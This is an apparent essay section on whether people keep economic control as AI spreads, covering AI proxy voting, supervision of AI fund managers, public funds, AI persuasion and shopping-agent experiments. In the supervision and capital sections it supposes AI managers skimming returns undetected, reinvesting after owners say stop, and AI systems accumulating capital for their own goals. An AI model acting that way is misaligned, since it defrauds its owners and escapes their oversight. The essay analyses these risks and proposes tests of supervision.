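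The three managers' share of the votes is higher than their share of the stock, because many other owners don't vote. Individual investors voted 28 per cent of their shares in 2025 and institutions voted 76.6 per cent, according to the same forum's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*. If the three managers hold 20 per cent of a company's shares and vote them all, while owners as a whole vote 80 per cent, the three cast a quarter of the votes. Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020) gives the same figure for the S&P 500.

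The managers gain little from using these votes well. Suppose an index fund charges 0.05 per cent a year and owns $1 billion of a company's shares. If its staff raise the company's value by 1 per cent, the fund's investors gain $10 million, but the manager earns only $5,000 a year more in fees. The forum's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) reports that the ten largest American fund managers side with company management more often than the next forty do, and this weak incentive may help to explain why. But Vanguard's head of stewardship told Goswami that his firm judges each dispute separately, and BlackRock and Vanguard helped an activist investor win a fight at the medical-device company Masimo in 2024.

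All three managers now let some customers decide how the fund votes their part of the shares. Most who do so pick a ready-made policy, such as one that favours environmental proposals, which the fund then applies automatically. Few have taken up the offer. Of the 10 million Vanguard investors who could choose in 2024, 82,000 did, or less than 1 per cent. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) puts participation in Vanguard's pilot at 2 per cent.

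*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 900 funds offered the option in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, and that over 400,000 shareholders had enrolled. Those shareholders are still a tiny part of the investing public. People might take more interest if dividends were their only income, but a single household's vote would carry no more weight than it does now.

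### AI systems that vote and invest

Fund managers vote at thousands of company meetings a year, and many have relied on advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management replaced both with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, for its American votes. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says the system analyses more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. Fortune (2026) wrote that the firm, which manages over $7 trillion, would rely solely on the platform. But Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* says J.P. Morgan's own staff will make the decisions with the system's help.

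The difference between the two accounts depends on how often staff reject a recommendation, and J.P. Morgan hasn't published that number. The closest evidence comes from the human advisers that Proxy IQ replaced. In 2018 the American Council for Capital Formation, a business-backed group critical of these advisers, counted 175 investment managers with over $5 trillion between them who had voted with ISS more than 95 per cent of the time. Some of them may have read every recommendation and agreed, but a manager who reviews thousands of votes and changes almost none is doing little to direct them.

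EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* points out that whoever designs a voting system could also decide close contests by choosing which data it uses and how much weight each kind gets. Companies would then lobby over those choices, and ordinary investors are even less likely to follow that debate.

AI systems have less freedom over where large institutions put their money. About half of the 700 employees at Norway's public wealth fund write their own AI tools with Anthropic's Claude, but they use them mostly to gather information, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026). Fund officials say the tools still make too many mistakes to choose investments. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of AI, expects agents to eventually make some limited decisions while staff only monitor them.

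In autumn 2025 a company called Nof1 tried full delegation on a small scale, giving each of six language models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two weeks without human help. Two made money and four lost it, including GPT-5, which lost more than half. Models have improved a lot since, and two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, so the trial mainly shows that handing over the decisions is technically easy.

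AI could also give small investors more control. Fulay and colleagues propose that each investor have an AI representative, which learns her views from interviews and past choices and estimates how likely she would be to support each proposal. The fund then adds up the estimates, weighted by how much each person has invested:

support = Σ vᵢπᵢ

Here vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund and πᵢ is the probability that she would vote yes. If three investors own 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a fund, and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, support is 65 per cent. The fund can split its votes in that proportion or cast them all in favour.

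This would solve the problem of people having no time to vote and reflect their opinions more closely than a ready-made policy. Fulay and colleagues warn that it might represent some groups less accurately than others, and that people might disengage altogether. An investor who never checks her representative wouldn't know if it had misunderstood her. Even a perfect representative would leave the 60 per cent owner with six times the weight of the 10 per cent owner.

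### What a citizen with a public fund decides

Norwegians own their wealth fund equally and control it through elections. The finance ministry sets the mix of investments that the fund has to follow closely, and the central bank's board sets further limits for the bank's investment arm. By mid-2026, technology companies made up about 32 per cent of the fund's shares, up from 20 per cent five years earlier, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). The fund's deputy chief executive called this "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken". So a large change in what Norwegians own happened without anyone in Norway deciding on it.

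The fund's staff also make many small decisions. They voted on 108,325 resolutions in 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*. They backed 73 environmental and social proposals, down from 160 the year before, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. A citizen who disliked that could vote for another party, but would be one of about four million voters, who have many other issues to consider.

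But elected politicians can overrule the fund when they care enough. Under its ethics rules, the fund might have had to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government. In November 2025 parliament suspended those rules by 85 votes to 17. The finance minister said that the United States had publicly raised concerns after the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). In October 2026 an expert committee proposed that the central bank, rather than the independent ethics council, should decide what to do about companies that may have behaved badly. The bank would normally try to change a company's behaviour before selling its shares, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). So Norwegians' representatives do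 control the fund, but a small country may not be free to use its shares as it likes.

Public ownership can come with even less control. The American government took a stake in Intel in 2025 without a board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) support public stakes but complain that the public had almost no part in this deal or in the two dozen or so that followed. A citizen's share in a fund like this would provide income but very little control.

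### Why owners might stop checking

Owners may stop supervising AI systems once supervision costs more than it saves. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 investment decisions a year and gets 50 wrong. People review all of them, catching 30 of the mistakes but also overruling 10 good decisions. If each error by the system or the reviewers costs $10,000, review saves $200,000 a year before salaries. If a better system makes only five mistakes, and the reviewers catch three but still overrule 10 good decisions, review loses $70,000 a year before salaries.

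*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that gave job applicants a computer-scored test. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

Review may still be worthwhile because it prevents rare disasters. If reviewers cost $500,000 a year and would stop a $20 million mistake that happens once every 20 years, they save an average of $1 million a year. But in most years a rival without reviewers will report profits $570,000 higher. Investors who judge managers by recent results will move their money to the rival, and the remaining human approvals could eventually become a formality. An owner like Norway's fund faces less pressure, since its chief executive says it can take its time because it invests for the long term.

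The usual reply is that owners can judge an AI manager by its results without understanding each decision, just as a passenger who can't fly a plane can tell whether it has landed in the right city. If the manager loses money, the owners can hire another.

How well this works depends on how quickly they would notice. Suppose a manager earns d percentage points a year less than it should, and luck moves its yearly results up or down by σ points, measured as a standard deviation. By the usual statistical standard, the owner can be fairly confident that something is wrong after about

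(2σ/d)² years

| Yearly shortfall | Luck of 1 point (close to an index fund) | Luck of 5 points (an active fund) | Luck of 10 points (a few risky bets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| 2 points | 1 year | 25 years | 100 years |
| 5 points | 2 months | 4 years | 16 years |

Owners would soon catch a manager who lost large sums, and anyone could tell if an index fund was falling behind its index. But an AI manager that skimmed 1 percentage point a year from an actively managed fund could go undetected for longer than the owner's lifetime. Owners also can't tell from returns whether a company is doing something they would hate. Replacing the manager helps only if the alternatives are different, and they may not be if most managers rent the same few AI models.

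Fund managers could test their supervision of AI systems by mixing deliberately bad recommendations with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays. If reviewers kept catching the planted errors as AI systems improved, and their changes to other recommendations improved results, owners would still be in control in a meaningful sense. If reviewers approved nearly everything, owners would be relying on the system's good behaviour.

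### Property as an entry in a register

An owner whose manager is faithful can still lose everything to the state. Kulveit points out that a property right is often just an entry in a database that a state or a company keeps. The entry has value because courts and police will enforce it, which takes force, the ability to find out what is going on, and the will to rule against powerful people. So assuming that property will be secure after full automation means also assuming a particular kind of government. Kulveit adds that despotic, communist and colonial regimes have all shown how much private property depends on power.

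The best reason to expect weak owners to keep their rights is that the same property law protects strong owners. A retired nurse and a billionaire may own identical shares in the same fund, and a government that seized hers would alarm him. This is a good reason for weak owners to hold ordinary shares rather than a special kind of account that strong owners don't have.

But governments can take property from some owners and not others. In 1306 Philip IV of France expelled the country's Jews and took their property, but let other people keep theirs. In 2010 the Hungarian government told about three million members of private pension funds that they would stop earning a state pension unless they moved their savings to the state. Nearly all of them did, and the government took over assets worth about a tenth of the country's GDP. Most of the savers had jobs and votes. So being needed doesn't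 reliably protect people's savings even now, although the Hungarians did get a state pension in return.

Some writers suggest letting AI systems own property too, which would give them a reason to support the laws that protect everyone's property. Mowshowitz doubts this would help people for long. He expects AI systems to end up with most of the capital, and thinks they might then agree to respect one another's property but not people's, just as powerful groups have often disregarded the property of rich but powerless ones.

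### What oil has done to governments

States that live on oil come closest to not depending on their citizens' work, so Drago and Laine use them as a warning. Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil has done to democracy.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries with larger oil exports relative to their economies were less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and other differences. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can tax people lightly and buy their support, they can spend more on soldiers and police, and their economies may get rich without the education and specialised jobs that help people to organise.

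This kind of comparison can mislead, since a country may have been autocratic long before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as early as 1800, and checked whether oil countries had democratised less than similar neighbours without oil. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made countries more autocratic, and in some tests it made them more democratic.

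*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that treating the whole period as one hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and in the same data, oil began to hold democracy back. *More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui, 2011) used the size of oil discoveries, which depends mostly on geology. It estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq had, left a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after 30 years than its earlier trend implied.

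Together, these studies suggest that oil revenue can do serious damage when the government collects it, but they don't show that it must. This matters for plans to have governments collect AI profits on people's behalf.

Democracy is only part of what people stand to lose. Qatar isn't a democracy, but its citizens get free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, on much worse terms. This counts against the view that states look after the people they need, because in Qatar the most needed people are treated worst and citizenship matters more. Rulers can also keep the money, as in Equatorial Guinea. Oil gave the country one of the highest incomes per head in Africa, but a 2006 survey found about three quarters of the population in poverty.

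Gulf rulers also spend more when they fear unrest. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food. Bahrain's rulers had less money and faced a larger revolt. They had recruited many of their police abroad, and they brought in Saudi troops to help crush the revolt. In Tunisia, the army had refused to save the president, who fled. These are only a few cases, but they fit the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that soldiers who might refuse orders protect everyone else.

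Rulers of oil states, even Qatar's, need soldiers, engineers and foreign allies, any of whom can make demands. A government with robot workers and robot police would need none of them, so comparisons with oil states may understate the risks of full automation. On the other hand, many oil states had weak institutions when the oil money arrived, which makes the comparison too pessimistic for a country with strong ones.

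### What protects the money in Norway and Alaska

Norway had been a democracy with a capable civil service for generations before oil companies made the first big discovery there in 1969. Its government also kept taxing wages and consumer spending, so it still needed a working population. The limit on spending from Norway's oil fund is a political agreement that parliament could drop at any time. It has lasted because the main parties support it and voters can see what the fund is worth.

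But the state increasingly relies on the fund, which now pays for about a quarter of public spending, up from a tenth a decade ago, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful celui mai mare fond suveran din lume*, a Romanian report on a speech by the fund's chief executive. He warned Norwegians that a market collapse could wipe out the fund, and that this was no longer entirely improbable.

Alaska's constitution has protected the capital in the state's Permanent Fund since 1976, and politicians can't spend it without a public vote. The constitution doesn't protect the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 per cent said no. In 2016, with oil revenue falling, the governor vetoed half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature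 has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending.

Politicians cut Alaska's dividend even though almost every voter receives it and most adults there work, but the fund's capital survived. If that is typical, a household that owns shares is safer than one that relies on a payment politicians have to renew, and a public fund should have constitutional protection for its payouts as well as its capital. Neither Alaska nor Norway shows what happens when a government doesn't need its people, since people in both places still work and pay for much of what their governments do.

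### Why pensioners do so well

Pensioners have no labour to withhold, yet politicians in rich countries are wary of upsetting them. About 75 per cent of Americans aged 65 or over said they voted in 2024, compared with 48 per cent of those under 25. In 2024 Britain's new government took a winter heating payment away from around ten million pensioners. After a public outcry, it restored the payment to about nine million of them the following year.

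Transfers may even have created this strength. Campbell (2003), in *How Policies Make Citizens*, used decades of surveys to trace how Social Security, the American state pension, turned older people from a relatively inactive group into one of the most politically active. The pension gave them money, free time and something to defend, and they wrote to Congress in large numbers when politicians threatened it. Poorer pensioners, who depended on it most, were especially active in defending it. This is good evidence that people who live on state payments need not become politically weak.

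Votes may not fully explain why governments pay pensions. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and populations. One possible explanation is that workers defend pensions out of self-interest, because they would have to support their parents if the state didn't, and nearly all of them expect to be old one day. Those motives would disappear if nobody worked.

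Groups with fewer allies do worse. Supplemental Security Income, an American payment for poor people who are old or disabled, limits a single person's savings to $2,000. That limit hasn't changed since 1989, and would be more than $5,000 if it had kept up with prices. Payments also depend on the government having money. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when its government couldn't borrow and foreign lenders demanded spending cuts, and pensioners' votes didn't prevent it.

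If most people lived on public payments, they would have as much free time as pensioners and a much larger share of the vote. But unlike pensioners, they wouldn't have workers on their side, and the government wouldn't need workers' taxes to pay them. No country has been in that position, so we can't tell from history whether their rights would last. The best evidence would come from comparing countries as AI profits replace taxes on wages at different speeds. If payments and property were as secure in the countries whose governments depended least on workers as they were elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit's view. If governments started cutting payments or taking savings soon after they automated their police and armies, that would be strong evidence for it, though by then it might be too late for people to do much about it.

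## Can human wants be predicted, changed or outspent?

People who keep an income, whether from shares or from the state, can still influence what firms make by choosing how to spend it, because firms have to find out what customers want and supply it. With good enough AI, a firm might guess what they want without asking, or persuade them to want something else. It might also give their wants less weight if machines became its main customers.

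### Games designed without people

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people understand other people's tastes better than AI does. In their first study, 296 Americans each designed three simple computer games. They started from plain black-and-white versions and had three rounds to tell an AI coding agent how to improve each one. Then, as customers, they stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A random draw set the actual price, so nobody gained by naming a false figure, and designers earned whatever their customers said they would pay.

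An AI system working alone designed some of the games. It received one standard request to make the plain game more creative, engaging and fun, and it wrote one paragraph of ideas for the same coding agent. It couldn't try out the result or revise it. Customers were still willing to pay an average of $0.47 for its games, compared with $0.37 for those that people had designed.

The second study recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. In the third, 549 new customers valued games from all three sources. They also valued the professionals' games less than the AI's, but the gap was about half that between the amateurs' games and the AI's in the first study. Customers rated the AI's games as more creative, and there was no sign of a small group of star designers who beat the AI's best work.

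The designers had expected their own games to fetch more than the AI's: 9 cents more according to the amateurs, and 17 cents more according to the professionals. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. One possible reason for the AI's success is that it had more ideas. Its instructions averaged 235 words per game, compared with 89 for professionals and 60 for amateurs.

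Disclosing a game's designer to customers had no detectable effect on what they would pay. In the first and third studies combined, they would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. This is evidence against a general demand for human-made goods, but the test was narrow. The "human" games came from people working with an AI, and customers knew it. Wanting a hand-thrown pot or a human nurse is also quite different from wanting a game designed this way.

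The experiment shows that an AI system can predict popular taste well enough to beat most people at pleasing strangers. It doesn't show whether players would return to a game the next day or tire of one system's ideas after a hundred games. The human designers also had only minutes to work. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether the result extends to music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money. A test in which customers live with a product for a year, and designers have time to learn from them, would give much better evidence of whether human taste keeps its value.

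### Predicting one person

The AI system in that experiment had no information about any particular customer. Firms would also like to know what individuals want, and some now have language models answer surveys in place of people.

Language models can predict the preferences of groups of consumers well. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports a test by Maier and colleagues on 57 consumer surveys, in which GPT-4o reached about 90 per cent of the highest correlation that the noise in human answers would allow. Estimates of what people will pay have been less accurate. In a laptop study by Brand and colleagues, an older model's estimates of what people would pay for extra storage and memory were 64 to 90 per cent of the human figures.

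Models are much worse at predicting individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to over 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article. In the table, an accuracy of 1 means the model always gave the person's exact answer. The correlation measures how well it predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

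| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from the 500 answers were hardly more accurate than twins built from facts such as age, income and political party. With a correlation of 0.20, knowing the twin's answer shrinks the typical error in guessing the person's answer by only about 2 per cent, since √(1 − 0.2²) is 0.98. The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would estimate the average about as well.

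Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found similar problems when they compared four models' answers with real surveys of American attitudes and of values in 63 countries. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method, which relied on the answers of similar people. On values, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that method. They also stereotyped people. Political leanings explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in one model's answers. A company that used the models to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

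Larger models stereotyped at least as much as smaller ones, so the problem may not go away as models improve. However, Chen and colleagues gave the models only demographic details, and stronger models than the four they tested were available by late 2026. Another audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), found that AI respondents can also mislead researchers about causes. In four of the seven cases where the human data showed no significant indirect effect of one measure on another, the AI data showed one.

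Real shopping has been hard to predict too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites a test on 31,865 online shopping sessions in which the best language model correctly predicted a shopper's next action less than 12 per cent of the time.

So AI systems are already good at pleasing people in aggregate but poor at predicting what any one person will do. None of these tests shows what a large retailer could do with ten years of a customer's purchases. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that a model can match what people say in surveys without predicting what they do when something is at stake, so survey answers don't settle the question either. A better test would have models predict real purchases from each person's history and compare those predictions with a simple rule, such as assuming that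 people will buy what they bought last time. If the models' lead over the rule kept growing, people would be losing their position as the only good source of information about their own wants.

### Why an accurate prediction may not help the buyer

Accurate predictions would help firms make what people want, but could also let firms charge more for it. Suppose three people would pay at most $10, $7 and $4 for a game that costs $1 to supply.

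| What the seller knows | Prices | Who gets the game | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the spread of maximum prices | $7 for everyone | First two | $12 | $3 |
| Each person's maximum price | $10, $7 and $4 | All three | $18 | $0 |

Better predictions make production match human wants more closely, since the third person now gets a game she values above its cost. But the buyers as a group are worse off, because the first one loses the $3 she used to save. So producers can make exactly what people want without those wants giving people any bargaining power.

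Competition could give it back. A rival with the same information could offer the first buyer the game for $9, and the two sellers might bid the price down towards $1. Being able to go to another seller would then protect her, even though both sellers can predict what she would pay.

### How persuasive AI is

A firm that can't or won't supply what people want can try to change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion in politics and charity, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion,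 compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and earned more if they did well against the AI. For the last row, they had also practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

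AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

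In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with AI raised it by 21 pence. Because donating cost people money, the other results are harder to dismiss as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

However, most of the change in opinion didn't last. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

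A brief effect is enough to win a sale or a vote on the same day. But the follow-up suggests that people's wants are more stable than their answers right after a conversation imply. It does not show what happens to someone who talks to the same assistant every day for years, which is closer to how people may come to use AI.

### Assistants that sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested persuasion in a shop where 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a free book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. The last column shows how accurately people could name the promoted books afterwards, with anyone who had noticed nothing scored as zero.

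| How people chose their book | Chose a sponsored book | Named the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI chat told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search engine to an AI chat made little difference until the researchers told it to persuade. Labels, the usual remedy for hidden advertising, barely helped.

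The participants may have been easy to steer because they didn't much care which book they got. Most took $1 instead of their book when offered the choice. People the AI had persuaded were about as likely to keep their books as those who had used the search engine, and most of those who kept them didn't change their minds after learning about the experiment. So it isn't clear that they were worse off. But a publisher who looked at their choices would have seen a strong preference for books that had been picked at random.

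AI can also write advertisements. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports an experiment with 800 people. Participants preferred AI-written advertisements to human-written ones 59.1 per cent of the time when both used general appeals such as authority or scarcity. When the advertisements were tailored to people's personalities, AI did no better than the human writers. That fits the results on prediction, where AI was also better at predicting people in general than individuals.

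### Agents that buy

An AI agent that shops for someone could protect her from this kind of selling, since it can read every listing without getting tired. But she has to trust its choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time. The newest models tested, from 2025, almost always obeyed a stated budget, colour or brand.

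When the user hadn't said what she wanted, the agents showed preferences of their own. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three favoured products in the top row of the page. The estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that, if all eight products were identical, it would choose the one in the top left corner about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a shopper with no bias. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. Some agents also overlooked a slightly cheaper version of the same product.

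Sellers can exploit such habits. In a quarter of the experiments, a second AI system significantly increased its product's share of sales just by rewriting the description.

Buecheler and colleagues measured how much this kind of influence is worth. They showed AI agents two matching products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. They did this 113,472 times with headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, six of the added sentences looked equally strong, because each led agents to choose the product at least 95 per cent of the time. But the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. On a $100 pair of headphones, one of these sentences could therefore be worth between $1.60 and $21.40 to the seller.

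An agent has a reason to pay more if the sentence contains true and useful information, such as how many people have bought the product. It has no such reason to prefer "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", because the two mean the same thing, yet this change of wording had one of the largest effects. The user would see only the recommendation. A seller who has learned what influences the agents has less need to please the user.

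### Wants that sellers can change

Consumer sovereignty, the idea that customers ultimately decide what firms make, assumes that sellers have to take customers' wants as given. If sellers can change those wants, they will either do so or make what customers already want, whichever is cheaper.

Suppose a shop earns $2 on each book its customers would choose for themselves and $5 on each book it would rather sell them. If an AI assistant raises the share of customers who take the second kind from 22.4 to 61.2 per cent, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the shop earns about $1.16 more per customer (0.388 × $3). To sell as many of those books without the assistant, it would have had to improve them or cut their price. The shop gains as long as it spends less than $1.16 per customer on persuasion, and a short conversation with an AI system probably costs a few cents.

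Some wants are harder for an assistant to change because they come from physical needs, such as a diabetic's need for insulin. Rival sellers can also argue back, though that might leave the buyer with two persuasive assistants and no neutral one. If both sellers rent the same AI model, its developer can influence the outcome because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the developer can decide what the model can be used to argue for.

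Kulveit thinks the gap between people and AI systems could grow much wider. He compares people dealing with far more capable systems to a five-year-old with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by explaining its consequences, showing her something new or raising her in their own religion, so they seldom need to bully or trick her. She also knows much less about the world than adults do, which makes her easy to exploit, and the law protects her from some kinds of exploitation. Kulveit suggests that adults may one day need similar protection, and that economists could then no longer assume people should be left to pursue their own preferences.

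The evidence so far doesn't show a gap that large. An AI system that writes at human speed only ties with a good debater, and a parent doesn't need 37 factual claims to change a five-year-old's mind. The comparison may also be too generous to sellers, since most parents want their children to grow up and decide for themselves, while sellers don't want this for their customers. Adults could get more protection without being treated as children in everything. Many countries already restrict gambling and addictive drugs but leave most other purchases alone.

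A retailer could test how changeable wants are by randomly giving some customers a persuasive assistant and others a neutral one for a year, then giving everyone the neutral one. If the first group soon went back to buying what the second group bought, the persuasion would not have lastingly changed their wants, and sellers would have to keep paying for it to keep influencing purchases. If the difference lasted or grew, what people bought would be poor evidence of what they had wanted before the seller influenced them.

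### Customers that are machines

Even if people's wants stay stable and private, they might come to account for a small part of what firms sell, because firms can also sell to other firms. A data centre buys electricity, the power company buys robots to maintain its lines, and the robot maker rents computing power from the data centre. All three can grow by selling to one another while their sales to households stay the same. This weakens the common argument that automation can't leave people without money to spend because firms need customers.

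No single firm would gain by giving people money to spend, either. If it handed out $100 and the recipients spent 2 per cent of that on its products, a firm that made 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would get $1 back. Total spending need not collapse when wages do, because the income goes to the owners of machines, who can use it to buy more machines. (There could still be a slump if they held on to the money instead.)

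Kulveit and colleagues put American household spending at about 70 per cent of output. Suppose that people's consumption grows by 3 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 10 per cent. After t years, the share of output that people consume is

0.70 × (1.03/1.10)^t

| Year | Total output | What people consume | Everything else | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
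| 10 | 259 | 94 | 165 | 36% |
| 20 | 673 | 126 | 546 | 19% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 170 | 1,575 | 10% |

After 20 years people consume 81 per cent more, so they would probably think times were good. But everything else, mostly investment in new machines, has grown 18-fold, and an ambitious engineer or a construction company would look there first for work. The growth rates are invented, and people's consumption might well grow faster than 3 per cent in such a rich economy.

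Kulveit and colleagues worry that an economy like this might stop maintaining the supply chains and infrastructure that people need to survive, while still giving them plenty of cheap digital entertainment. A fall in human goods to 19 per cent of output wouldn't cause that by itself, because the market for them would still be larger than it is today and somebody would want the profit from serving it. The danger arises if machines compete with people for something that stays scarce, such as land or energy, because the machine side of the economy could pay far more for it.

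### Whom the investment is for

A falling consumption share doesn't prove that people have lost control of the economy. An owner who builds a second robot factory instead of buying a yacht may be planning to consume more later, or may like owning factories. Either way, the factory exists because a person wanted it. If owners could switch the 546 units of other output to homes and hospitals whenever they liked, the 19 per cent consumption share would reflect their patience rather than a loss of control. However, this argument applies only to owners.

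The defence fails if AI systems come to hold wealth or pursue goals of their own. Kulveit points out that if an AI system owned capital and spent it on its own goals, the spending would count as consumption, like a household's, even if no person benefited. The law doesn't let AI systems own property at present, but Kulveit and colleagues think some might in effect own themselves. A company could come close to this without any change in the law if its shareholders stopped checking what its AI managers did with the profits.

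Suppose such systems started with 1 per cent of all capital, earned 10 per cent a year and reinvested everything, while people earned the same return but consumed half of it. The systems' capital would grow by 10 per cent a year and people's by 5 per cent, so after a century the systems would control about half of all capital. At a return of 20 per cent, this would take 53 years. People could prevent it by saving more, but they would have to consume less. They could also tax the systems or refuse to let them hold capital.

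National accounts show how much of a country's output households consume, but they don't show who could redirect the rest. It would become clearer who could when owners tried to take money out. If households consumed a smaller share of output but companies paid higher dividends whenever their shareholders voted for them, investment would still be serving people. If growing pools of capital were closed to withdrawals by any person, or AI managers kept reinvesting after their owners told them to stop, that would be evidence that machines had begun to produce for themselves.
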